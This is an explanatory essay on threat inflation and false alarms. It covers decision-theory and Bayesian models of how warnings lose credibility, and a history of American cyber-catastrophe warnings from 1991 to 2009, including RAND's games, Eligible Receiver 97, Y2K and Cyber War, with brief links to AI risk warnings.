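# Cyber threat inflation and the credibility of AI risk warnings

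## What threat inflation is, and how a warning can lose credibility

Threat inflation is the effort to raise more alarm about a danger than the evidence warrants. Political scientists have mainly used the term for how governments win support for wars and military spending, and critics of cybersecurity policy later took it up. Since the early 1990s, officials, companies and journalists have warned that hackers could black out cities, freeze banks or cut a country's communications, often on evidence that the public could not check. Critics use the term "cyber-doom scenario" for an imagined catastrophic cyberattack presented with a demand for action. Since 2019, people who warn about artificial intelligence have also been accused of exaggeration, while evidence that AI systems can do real damage has grown. The practical worry in both cases is that people who have seen earlier warnings come to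 nothing may ignore one that deserves attention.

The usual definition of threat inflation comes from Thrall and Cramer, two political scientists who edited a 2009 volume on fear in American foreign policy. They define it as an effort by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". Someone can exaggerate a threat's urgency without exaggerating its scope, for example by presenting a real danger thirty years off as next year's emergency but describing its size accurately. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) applies the definition to cybersecurity. The elites it lists include members of Congress, defence contractors, journalists, academics and intelligence officials, each with their own motives.

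### Who does the disinterested analysis?

Disinterested assessments of national security threats are hard to get. An assessment should estimate how much damage an attack would do, whether a particular adversary could carry it out, and how likely that adversary is to try. Outsiders can seldom estimate any of these. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, an account of American defence politics, points out that few organisations can afford the surveillance needed to locate foreign missiles. Most information about threats therefore comes from governments and the analysts tied to them, so the people who know most have budgets and policies at stake. Their critics have interests too. The Cato Institute, for example, is a libertarian think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad.

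In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) note that calling a threat exaggerated implies there is a real level to compare it with. They treat security as a product of politics and language, and suggest that a warning gets called exaggerated when it fails to persuade its audience. That may be how people often use the word, but a warning can persuade its audience and still be exaggerated. In 2002 and 2003 the Bush administration persuaded most Americans that Iraq posed an extreme and immediate threat, and almost none of its claims held up.

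Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, drew from that episode several signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution. One is a claim outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible, though applying this test requires deciding who those experts are. Another is asserting the worst case on several largely unrelated factual questions, since honest analysis would rarely reach the worst case on all of them. The signs also include double standards in weighing intelligence and circular reasoning. Administration officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the supposed weapons as evidence of the intentions. A reader with no security clearance can spot such circular reasoning without knowing how large the threat really was.

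Brito and Watkins accept that the risks to networks are real, but complain that those who warned most loudly offered little evidence that the public could verify. Without reviewable evidence, which people outside the body giving the warning can inspect and test, listeners have only the speaker's reputation to go on. Press coverage does not always supply such evidence. In September 2002 the *New York Times*, relying entirely on anonymous administration sources, reported on its front page that Iraq had sought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the article on television to support the administration's case. Viewers could easily have taken the article as independent confirmation, but its claim came from the administration too. Experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes were unsuitable for enrichment.

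A warning may be true even if outsiders can't review the evidence for it. Intelligence agencies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, and secrecy alone doesn't prove that a threat is either exaggerated or real.

### How a true statement can mislead

Threat inflation need not involve lying. The Cato Institute gives the example of a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire who hears about the danger of avalanches through stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies. Every story may be true, but the speaker leaves out that avalanches on that slope are extremely unlikely. Speakers can also inflate a threat by grouping different dangers under one name. Brito and Watkins describe how the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so that the more likely but lesser danger of chemical weapons made the far more destructive nuclear danger seem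 more likely too.

Three kinds of claim are similarly easy to confuse in warnings about computers. A capability claim is that something can be done, for example that a piece of software can open a power grid's circuit breakers. A use claim is that someone is doing it, for example that a foreign military unit has put that software inside a power company. A harm claim is that damage resulted, for example that a city lost its electricity. Each needs separate evidence. A laboratory demonstration can establish the capability, but not whether anyone has a motive to use it or whether the company's engineers would restore power within the hour.

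A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. It may be accurate, as when a doctor describes lung cancer to a smoker. Securitization, a concept from a group of security scholars known as the Copenhagen School, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. In Hansen and Nissenbaum's account, a securitized issue leaves ordinary political debate, and governments handle it quickly and sometimes outside the normal rules. Securitization succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. A government can securitize a real danger, so securitizing a threat is different from inflating it. However, a speaker who wants exceptional powers has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

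Cyber-doom scenarios were unusually open to dispute because nothing like them had happened. Cold War planners who imagined a nuclear exchange could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but people who imagined cascading failures through power, finance and communications had no precedent, so they compared them to a past military attack by speaking of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that this reliance on the future exposes the speaker to charges of exaggeration, while the size of the imagined catastrophe makes the warning risky to ignore.

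### Four histories behind a false alarm

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the predicted event, whether or not the warner was right to give it. At least four quite different sequences of events can lead to one.

The warner may have exaggerated on purpose. In 1947 President Harry Truman wanted money from a war-weary Congress to keep communists out of power in Greece and Turkey, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people". Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, recounts this and a later memo in which Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told staff to "keep elevating the threat". Such documents are valuable because intentions are otherwise hard to establish. Rosenberg reserves the term "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration, and uses "threat emphasis" for speakers who sincerely believe that the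 danger is massive. Thrall and Cramer's definition doesn't depend on sincerity, which makes it easier to apply, because a critic can compare the claim with the evidence without having to establish what the speaker believed.

The warner may also have made an honest mistake, through poor information or poor judgement. Scholars are perhaps too quick to accept this explanation. The Cato Institute's account suggests that they like it because it gives them the job of correcting the government's perceptions, and because the remedies threaten nobody's budget. A sincere overstatement can still do harm. After Truman described communism as a global threat, Republicans used the same logic to demand aid for the Chinese Nationalists. Truman had warned that this would be "pouring money down a rat hole", but he approved the aid in 1948 to protect the Marshall Plan.

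A warning can also be right when the event was unlikely and didn't happen. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a flood should see no flood about nine times out of ten. Such forecasts should be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast, but a hundred 10% forecasts with no floods would suggest that the forecaster was overstating the risk.

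Finally, the warning may have prevented the harm by prompting people to repair the fault or strengthen their defences. Observers who see only that nothing happened may conclude that the preparation was unnecessary, an error known as the preparedness paradox. Arguments over Y2K, the date fault that programmers spent years repairing before January 2000, are about whether the repairs prevented harm or were unnecessary. Settling them requires a comparison with places that prepared less, because the absence of disaster alone doesn't show whether the preparation was needed.

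### When a warning is worth giving

Warning of unlikely threats can be rational even when most of the warnings are false alarms. Suppose that ignoring a real threat causes a loss of 100 units, and that a warning and the response to it use 1 unit and prevent the loss. If the threat has probability *p*, staying silent has an expected loss of 100*p*, so warning is better whenever *p* is above 1%. At exactly 1%, a warner raises on average 100 alarms for each real event, and these use 100 units to prevent a loss of 100. Up to 99 false alarms per event can therefore be rational. If the warner speaks only at 5%, there are 19 false alarms per event, and the 20 warnings use 20 units to prevent a loss of 100.

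The general rule is to warn when *p*, the probability of the event, exceeds *C/L*, the cost of responding divided by the loss avoided. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy. Responding to his cry costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, or $60, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should shout whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%, so as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three.

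Because of this asymmetry, some writers on AI risk would rather score each person's forecasts over time than ridicule every danger that fails to appear. The boy in the fable lied, but people now accuse anyone whose alarm came to nothing of "crying wolf", and fear of that accusation can keep people quiet until a danger is undeniable. The proposal is sound, but it works only for forecasts that someone can score, and no outcome could contradict a warning that gives neither a probability nor a date.

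A stronger objection is that the arithmetic assumes the warner and the listener bear the same losses. Suppose a blackout would cost a country 100 but the power company only 10, and an emergency inspection costs the company 1. The government should warn at any probability above 1%, but the company gains from an inspection only above 10%. A series of warnings at 5% is good public policy, yet the company loses money on average each time it responds. Its managers may reasonably stop reading the warnings, and will then miss the one that gives a probability of 50%.

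Researchers call a fall in response caused by earlier false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Roulston and Smith model it by letting the share of listeners who act, *q*, shrink as false alarms become more common. The expected cost of a warning is then *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*, because those who act pay *C* to respond and the rest face the loss *L* with probability *p*. In one version, a response costs 1% of the loss, listeners are mildly intolerant of false alarms, and forecasts of every probability are about equally common. The best probability threshold for issuing a warning then rises from 1% to about 30%. By their formula, roughly 79% of listeners respond at the higher threshold, compared with 40% at the lower one, and the average cost falls by about half.

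This is a real argument for holding some warnings back, but the gain depends on confident forecasts being fairly common. Where they are rare and listeners are quite intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that a higher threshold saves less than 5%, because listeners respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come. An unprecedented attack on critical infrastructure (the systems a society depends on, such as power, water and finance) looks much more like this case. Roulston and Smith also concede that the relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. They prefer that forecasters state the probability and leave the decision to the people who bear the costs.

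### How misses wear away trust

Stating a probability also changes how much a listener should learn from a miss. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the size of the change. The calculation that follows models a consistent listener and is not a finding about how people behave. Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018) did find, however, that flat recommendations were more prone to the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities in a laboratory game.

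A hypothetical listener is 80% sure that a source is calibrated, meaning that events the source calls 10% likely happen 10% of the time. The only alternative the listener considers is that the source is an alarmist whose warnings come true 1% of the time, whatever probability the source gives. After each outcome, the listener shifts belief towards the description that made it more probable.

| What the listener has seen | Probability if the source is reliable | Probability if the source is an alarmist | Trust afterwards |
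|---|---|---|---|
| One miss after "10% likely" | 90% | 99% | 78% |
| Ten misses after "10% likely" | 35% | 90% | 61% |
| One miss after "90% likely" | 10% | 99% | 29% |

The reliable source had a 0.9¹⁰ chance of ten misses, about 0.35, and the alarmist had a 0.99¹⁰ chance, about 0.90. Multiplying these by the starting beliefs gives 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 for the reliable source and 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 for the alarmist, so the probability that the source is reliable is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or 61%. After a single miss on a "90% likely" warning, the same calculation gives 0.08 and 0.198, so the probability is 29%. It would take about 24 misses at 10% to lower it as much as that one miss at 90%.

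Trust can also recover quickly. If the eleventh warning at 10% comes true, the listener's confidence that the source is reliable jumps from 61% to about 94%, because a reliable source was ten times as likely as an alarmist to be right. But the listener has to hear the number. If a headline turns "a 10% chance" into "experts warn of attack" and no attack comes, readers may mistake a cautious forecast for a confident one that failed.

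These figures assume the warnings are independent. Ten warnings about the same expected attack can fail together if they all rest on one piece of intelligence. In the extreme case, they count as a single miss and leave trust at 78%. The model also leaves out harm that a warning prevented. Suppose people who hear a warning stop half of the attacks that would otherwise have happened. An attack then follows a reliable "90% likely" warning only 45% of the time, so one miss should lower trust to about 69%. A listener who ignores the prevention will lower trust to 29%.

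## The first warnings of cyber catastrophe, 1991 to 2007

Warnings that an enemy could cripple the United States through its computers entered American politics in 1991. That year a board of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, wrote that tomorrow's terrorist might "do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". No major attack had happened yet, but the board argued that the country's luck would soon run out. Hansen and Nissenbaum treat the passage as an early example of computer security, a technical subject, becoming a matter of national security.

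In testimony to Congress the same year, Winn Schwartau, a former rock manager who had taken up the subject of information warfare, called the danger an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Conway (2008), in *Media, Fear and the Hyperreal*, credits him with the first use of the phrase.

The timing owed much to that year's Gulf War. Dunn Cavelty writes in *Unraveling the Stuxnet Effect* that American strategists at first celebrated what information technology had done for their forces, then began to worry about depending on it. Because no country could match the United States in open battle, they feared that a weaker enemy would attack power, finance and communications at home. The reasoning was plausible, but it was based on what an enemy ought to want and did not require evidence that any particular enemy had such a plan.

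### What speakers meant by Pearl Harbor

By 1995 defence contractors were using the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor". Elon University's archive of early internet predictions quotes Ronald Gove of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) as believing that the country faced one, and that an attacker needed little more than a PC, a modem and patience. Officials soon gave Congress similar warnings. CIA director John Deutch testified that information warfare ranked second only to terrorists with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, as a letter-writer recalled in Issues in Science and Technology's *Forum* (1999). Defense Secretary Leon Panetta was still using the comparison in 2012.

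Conway found 105 uses of the phrase and its variants in major world newspapers between 1994 and 2004, and considers that startlingly frequent. That averages only about ten a year across all those papers, though the search did not cover television or congressional hearings.

People also drew different lessons from the comparison with Pearl Harbor. Most listeners probably pictured a sudden, crippling blow, but Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, president of the Naval War College, thought the important resemblance was political. He expected Americans to take an abstract danger seriously only after an attack, and then to unite against it. William Tafoya, a retired FBI agent, thought of the commanders there who had dismissed warnings as foolish. His reading is the hardest to argue with, because it makes doubt look like negligence. But sceptics resemble those commanders only if an attack is coming,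 which was the question in dispute.

### RAND's "Day After" games

Officials rehearsed such an attack because nobody had seen one. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, ran a game called "The Day After... in Cyberspace" for the Defense Department between January and June 1995 and published the results in 1996. AI companies held their own "day after" exercises in 2026.

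*Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise run six times with senior security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies. In the scenario, set in 2000, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. Information systems then failed in the United States and elsewhere, apparently because of foreign attackers and domestic opponents of intervention. Players first advised on the opening crisis and then on the aftermath of a major attack. Finally, they returned to the present and chose measures that might have prevented the attack.

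A game like this can show whether a government would cope. Players wanted someone in the White House to take charge. They had no adequate way of telling an attack from an accident, and they disagreed about how closely police and foreign intelligence agencies should work together. These problems would matter even if an attack were unlikely. But the game couldn't show how likely an attack was, because its script included one. It also couldn't test whether distance protected the United States, because the script placed some of the failures there. Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) nevertheless presented that premise as a finding in its headline.

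Molander and colleagues were fairly candid about these limits. They looked for a consensus on how grave the threat was and found none, and in their shorter summary, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), they called it "largely a hypothetical problem". They also noticed that players almost always grew more worried as the game went on. The players may have been learning about real weaknesses, or spending hours on an imagined disaster may have made it seem more likely. RAND had no comparison group, such as one that spent the same hours studying how operators recover from failures, so the players' growing worry is weak evidence either way.

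The RAND team wrote that the president had no sound basis for decisions without a proper risk assessment, which nobody had yet done. They still concluded that key assumptions of American military strategy were obsolete. In 1999 Tafoya quoted that conclusion to show that the threat was serious, although it came from a game that assumed an attack.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The military exercise Eligible Receiver 97, held from 9 to 13 June 1997, included real break-ins. A team of about 35 people from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, played hostile states and used hacking tools that anyone could obtain. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) uses declassified documents to show that the exercise also included mock hostage-taking and a staged hijacking at sea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* separates the simulated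 attacks from the real ones.

| Target | What the team did | What remained an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Power systems | Simulated attacks, using weaknesses that assessors had identified | That attackers could cause blackouts, and for how long |
| Emergency telephone lines | Simulated an overload | That enough people would call at once |
| Defence computers | Broke into many systems | That an enemy would do the same and gain a military advantage |

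Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that the team hadn't been allowed to take down the power system, but "we made them prove that they knew how to do it". The Pentagon never published the proof, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the team had found a way into a working control system or had only described a plausible plan.

More is known about the telephone attack. The team imagined sending a mass e-mail claiming that the 911 emergency service had failed, and assumed that alarmed recipients would all dial 911 to check. George Smith, a writer on computer viruses, criticised the idea in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998). He pointed out that many internet users already recognised hoaxes and that many people who relied on 911 had no internet connection.

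Later accounts made the results sound stronger. Martelle writes that the team demonstrated an ability to compromise civilian infrastructure networks, which goes further than the briefing. SC Magazine, reporting on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, wrote that the NSA broke into the Defense Department's "entire network" in four days, but the phrase in the briefing is "many computer systems".

The break-ins that did happen exposed poor security and a military with little ability to detect an attack. By Martelle's account, they led to the first joint cyber command in December 1998. In February 1998, real intruders had entered defence computers as American forces prepared for possible hostilities in the Gulf. The Joint Chiefs' briefing lists a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case and ordinary hackers as the most likely one. The FBI traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California.

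### George Smith and the Pentagon's reply

Smith thought the teenagers were nuisances whom officials had mistaken for an enemy. He had a stronger case against the widely repeated figure of 250,000 hacker intrusions into Pentagon computers in 1995. The Defense Information Systems Agency had received about 500 reports that year. It believed that only 0.2% of intrusions were reported, so it multiplied by 500. Had it assumed 2%, the total would have been 25,000. Many intrusions surely did go unreported, but newspapers repeated the estimate as if it were a count.

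Smith also found cruder errors. An FBI magazine sent to 55,000 law enforcement professionals described a computer virus called "Clinton" that came from an April Fool's column. He pointed to financial interests as well. A 1997 Defense Science Board report recommended $580 million for computer security research, and one of its main authors was an executive at SAIC, Gove's employer, which sold security services. Smith wanted an independent group to assess the threat and publish its findings. He didn't deny that computers needed better protection.

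Hamre replied in the magazine's *Forum* that the NSA had recorded about 3,855 attempts to break into the department's unclassified systems from January to mid-November 1998, and that more than a hundred had gained full control of a machine. This was much better evidence than the 250,000 figure because it counted recorded incidents and separated attempts from successes. It supported the claim that people were breaking into the department's systems, but did not show that anyone could black out a city. Hamre also had a good reply about the February intrusions, which was that officials had to decide how to respond before they could tell who was responsible. He thought it unfair to dismiss experts because they worked for contractors, since industry councils, think tanks and academics had reached similar conclusions.

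Michael Vatis, who led the government's new infrastructure protection centre, added that several foreign governments had programmes for attacking computer systems. He cited the intelligence agencies, so readers couldn't check the claim. Rob Rosenberger, who ran a website about virus myths, asked why terrorists with such deadly weapons hadn't used them. Vatis had suggested that an adversary would consider America's ability to respond. That may explain why a government would hold back, but it is less convincing for a suicide bomber.

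Smith underestimated the threat from viruses. He thought people would probably not notice if someone released a few extra ones during a war, but they did notice the ILOVEYOU worm, which spread through e-mail attachments to millions of computers in May 2000.

### Y2K and the problem of prevented harm

Although Rosenberger was sceptical about cyberterrorism, he listed the Y2K problem beside earthquakes as a danger that justified spending. The problem arose because programmers had long stored years as two digits to save scarce memory. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 subtracted 65 from 99 and got 34. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. The program might stop, or it might carry on with a wrong number, which could be harder to spot. Some programs also omitted 29 February 2000, because programmers forgot that century years divisible by 400 are leap years.

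Programmers could expand every date to four digits, which meant altering stored records as well as code. A cheaper method, called windowing, postponed the fault by making the program read 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029 and the remaining numbers as years in the 1900s. Engineers also had to check the chips inside pumps, lifts and power stations, though many of these chips turned out not to use the date. Unlike the blackout in Eligible Receiver, the fault had a known date, and anyone with a copy of a system could set its clock forward and see what happened.

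The consultancy Gartner estimated that fixing the Y2K bug would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department put the US cost at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent roughly $8.5 billion. Some of the money went on new equipment that organisations would soon have needed anyway.

No country suffered a major breakdown on 1 January 2000, but there were scattered failures, including one at an American ground station that processed spy-satellite data. In the most serious known case, which came to light later, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. The year 2000 bug could hurt people where nobody had caught it, but one hospital's error isn't evidence that whole economies would have collapsed without repairs.

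Places that had prepared less for Y2K are a better test of whether the spending was necessary. Italy had started late, and the US State Department was worried enough about Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova to let embassy staff and their families leave before the new year. None of these countries had serious trouble. In the United States, an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing to prepare, yet the Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer problems on the first working day of 2000, roughly its usual number. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending had been unnecessary.

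Defenders of the repairs reply that the less-prepared places had less to repair. Russia depended less on computers than the United States, and small firms usually ran recent software bought from large companies. When Microsoft or a bank corrected its own programs, customers who had done nothing benefited too. A shopkeeper could also wait for a wrong date to appear and correct it by hand, which a bank with millions of linked accounts could not safely do. Every heavily computerised country made repairs, so there is no unrepaired one to compare them with, which would settle the matter.

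The evidence is therefore strong against the predictions of general collapse, but weaker against the repairs to large, old systems. It suggests many small organisations were right to wait. Sceptics of cyberterrorism later treated Y2K as a simpler case than this. OODA Loop's *Some Experts Say Cyberterrorism is Very Unlikely* reports experts comparing cyberterrorism to Y2K as much-publicised disasters that never came. That comparison leaves out the work programmers did between the Y2K warnings and the date itself.

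### Cyberterrorism after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made people more afraid of cyberattack, even though the hijackers used knives and airliners. Conway found that mentions of cyberterrorism in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* doubled afterwards. The press had mostly worried about hackers who might behave like terrorists, but its concern shifted to terrorists, above all al-Qaeda, who might learn to hack.

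The imagined attack barely changed, even as writers attributed it to different enemies. In a 1998 story for *Wired* magazine, the military analyst John Arquilla described an assault on the power grid that led to cascading blackouts and an explosion at a chemical plant. The attackers were a group of states including North Korea and Iraq, helped by a drug cartel. In *Black Ice* (2003), the journalist Dan Verton also described failures spreading through infrastructure, but his attackers were al-Qaeda members working with Russian hackers and disgruntled energy workers.

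There was little public evidence about al-Qaeda's skill with computers. In June 2001 Lawrence Gershwin, a senior CIA official, told Congress that foreign governments would be the main threat to American computers for the next five to ten years. He said terrorists preferred methods they could be sure would work, such as explosives. A year later Roger Cressey, a White House official, said that al-Qaeda had spent more time studying American computer weaknesses than the government had thought. He called an attack "a question of when, not if", but gave no date. Representative Lamar Smith of Texas said there was a 50% chance that al-Qaeda's next attack in the United States would include a cyberattack.

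Much of the argument depended on what people counted as cyberterrorism. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave Congress a widely used definition in 2000, quoted in *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse*. An attack had to have a political or social aim, and it had to result in violence against people or property, or at least enough harm to cause fear. Costly nuisances did not qualify. Conway found newspapers applying the word to defaced web pages, stolen credit card numbers and $400 worth of damage, and concluded that no true case had yet occurred. Coverage may have become more careful later. *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse* examined 535 news items from 2008 to 2013 and found the coverage more varied than critics had described.

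James Lewis, a former Clinton administration official, first saw the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995. Since then, he said, according to OODA Loop, there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks and no big headlines about cyberterrorism. If each attack had independently had even a 1 in 600 chance of being a major cyberattack, the chance of seeing none in 1,800 would have been only about 5%. Terrorists evidently preferred bombs, but the calculation assumes that their skills and preferences stayed the same, and it doesn't apply to attacks by governments.

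The warnings may also have distracted officials. Marcus Sachs, who had worked in the White House cybersecurity office, said in 2003 that the government was shocked in 2001 that the attack didn't come from cyberspace, because it had spent so much time preparing for one that did. His account may describe his own office better than the government as a whole, since people working on cybersecurity would naturally have been preparing for cyberattacks.

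### The first scholarly explanations

By the late 2000s, scholars were asking how a danger with so little evidence behind it had risen so high on the political agenda. Dunn Cavelty's *Cyber-Security and Threat Politics* (2008) explains this through "threat frames", ways of interpreting a situation that determine what counts as a threat and how to respond. A power company's engineers might see a fragile control system as a reliability problem and ask for spare parts, while a security official might see it as a target and ask for intelligence and military protection. Because the weakness is real, the official can demonstrate it without showing that any enemy intends to exploit it.

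Dunn Cavelty also describes how the idea of what needed protection expanded from military networks to society's whole way of life. People could then treat almost any computer failure as a sign of the larger danger. She explains how the warnings spread but does not settle whether they were true.

Hansen and Nissenbaum identified three features of this language. The first, which they call hypersecuritization, is the use of scenarios in which many disasters follow one another almost instantly. Their example is a second RAND game, held in March 1996, whose events included Russians looting Western banks, computer viruses causing plane and train crashes, and power failures at airbases. The term originally implied exaggeration, but they removed that from the definition.

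The second feature is an appeal to everyday experience. OnGuard Online, a US government website, warned people that sharing files could let in a virus or open their computers to intruders. Someone whose credit card number has been stolen may find it easier to believe that thieves could loot a whole bank, though that is far harder to do.

They call the third feature technification, which means treating a political question as one that only technical experts can answer. Their example is Estonia, where in April and May 2007 attackers disabled the websites of the president, parliament, news media and two largest banks by flooding them with traffic. The attacks followed the government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial. Press reports quoted many computer experts, including one who claimed that the attackers had infected up to a quarter of the world's computers. Few readers could judge that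 figure, and amid the talk of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the grievances of Estonia's Russian minority received little attention.

The *New York Times* called the episode "the first real war in cyberspace". But the attackers had not damaged electricity or transport, and nobody had shown that the Russian government was responsible. Estonia could not persuade its NATO allies to treat the attacks as military action, but they sent experts, and the following year NATO backed a cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

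## Cyber-doom at its height, and what policy followed, 2008 to 2015

Between 2008 and 2012, warnings of cyber catastrophe came from a think-tank commission, a best-selling book, front-page news stories and a serving defence secretary. Many of the people behind these warnings also wanted Congress to regulate the companies that run power grids and networks. In a 2011 article, Brito and Watkins checked the public evidence for the main claims. They found that little of it concerned a catastrophe and some of it was wrong.

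### Counting probes

In December 2008 a commission set up by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published advice on cybersecurity for the next president. Two members of Congress chaired the commission, which also included security consultants, academics and former officials. After hearing classified briefings, it warned that the United States was losing a battle "fought mainly in the shadows" and urged the government to regulate cyberspace.

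As evidence, they reported that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. A probe is usually an automated message that checks whether a computer responds or has a known weakness. Brito and Watkins compare probing to trying a doorknob, which any beginner can do. The number of probes doesn't show how many intruders got in or what they took. In 1998 John Hamre had at least separated attempted intrusions from successful ones.

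Other officials gave figures so different that they can hardly have been counting the same thing. Representative Adam Smith put the daily total for federal networks at "north of a million". Robert Lentz, who oversaw information security at the Defense Department, put it at 360 million for his department alone, more than 360 times the commission's figure.

Jeremy Epstein, a computer security specialist, defended the statistic in *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a blog post for Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP). He argued that if someone rattles your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. The security expert Marcus Ranum, whom Brito and Watkins quote, pointed out that worms and spammers constantly probe every website. This weakens Epstein's argument, because frequent probes don't show that one site is in more danger than others.

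The commission had better evidence of espionage, and listed several cases in which intruders had broken into government systems. It also thought the real damage from cyberattacks was the loss of information, which Brito and Watkins acknowledge only late in their article. But the commission went on to say that opponents had mapped American weaknesses and planned attacks, and that such attacks could deprive people of electricity, and stolen files are poor evidence for those claims.

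### Thousands dead in fifteen minutes

The most detailed doomsday scenario came from *Cyber War* (2010), by Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, and Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations. In their account, government networks collapse, refineries explode, chemical plants release chlorine, airliners collide and trains derail. Gas pipelines blow up, financial networks fail, satellites spin out of control and the whole country loses power. Several thousand Americans die, and cities begin to run out of food. Clarke and Knake wrote that several countries could do this "today, in fifteen minutes", and that "these are not hypotheticals".

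Most of the evidence Clarke and Knake gave that readers could check concerned denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm websites with traffic. Their examples included attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008, and American and South Korean websites in July 2009. They called such attacks primitive and suggested that nothing worse had happened because Russia and others were saving their best weapons for a real war.

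This explanation could have been true, since governments do hide weapons, but the absence of devastating attacks was also what one would expect if nobody could carry one out. The reasoning reminded Brito and Watkins of the Bush administration's argument that Americans should not wait for proof of Iraqi weapons in the form of a mushroom cloud. They contrasted this with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, because outside researchers could analyze its code.

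The scenario also shows one of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation, asserting the worst case on many questions at once. If an attacker had an even, independent chance of causing each of its nine kinds of disaster, all nine would happen together about once in 512 attempts. The true probability could be much higher, because a very capable attacker would probably succeed at several or none. But the attacker would need to understand refineries, railway signals and satellites, and Clarke and Knake offered no public evidence that anyone understood all of them.

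Security publications criticised the book, but the general press was kinder. A *New York Times* reviewer answered sceptics by noting that Clarke had warned two administrations about al-Qaeda before 2001. That was a good reason to listen to him, but it had little bearing on his claims about chemical plants. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Mortimer Zuckerman repeated the scenario and called for a new federal agency to regulate private networks. His only source was the book.

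Epstein found the book's tone "somewhat hysterical", but thought Clarke understood the kinds of attack that were possible. He objected, correctly, that there had been verified attacks on infrastructure such as water systems. In 2000 Vitek Boden used a laptop to take over the controls of a sewage plant in eastern Australia that had declined to hire him. According to Scientific American's *Hacked or hyped*, he released hundreds of thousands of gallons of raw sewage into parks and rivers. Boden's attack proves that a hacker can do physical damage, but it was one man polluting one district, on a much smaller scale than the scenario in *Cyber War*.

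### Two blackouts wrongly blamed on hackers

Clarke and Knake also cited two real power failures. One, in August 2003, cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. They suggested that the Slammer worm, which had spread across the internet that year, was partly to blame. A joint American and Canadian task force had already found in 2004 that malicious software did not contribute. Power lines in Ohio had sagged into overgrown trees, and the failure had spread from there.

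The other blackout happened in Brazil in 2007. Clarke and Knake blamed criminal hackers, as did the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which cited unnamed "prominent intelligence sources". The utility, the national grid operator and the energy regulator each investigated and concluded that soot and dust on high-voltage insulators had caused it. When Brazil suffered another blackout days after the broadcast, the American embassy found that hackers hadn't caused that one either.

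The Brazilian story seems to have grown out of a statement by Tom Donahue, a CIA official. In January 2008 he told utility companies that a cyberattack had cut power in several places outside the United States, and that extortion demands had followed. Brito and Watkins go too far in treating the Brazilian findings as disproof of his claim. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Donahue had not named the country, so he may have meant a different one. Nobody outside the government could check his claim without knowing where the attack had happened.

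Epstein accepted that hackers had not caused the 2003 blackout, but argued that an adversary could deliberately cause anything that can happen by accident. This is true of many failures and is a good reason to study them. But an attacker would have to break into the right computers and understand the grid well enough to start a cascade, so the blackout is much better evidence of how much harm a successful attack might do than of how likely one is.

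### How an anonymous claim reached Congress

On 8 April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page that spies from China, Russia and other countries had entered the American electricity grid and left software behind (Gorman, 2009, *Electricity Grid in U.S. Penetrated By Spies*). Its sources were current and former national security officials, whom it did not name. One of them said that China and Russia would try to turn the software on in a war. The article also said that the intruders had not tried to damage the grid, and that the officials saw no immediate danger and did not fully understand the intruders' motives.

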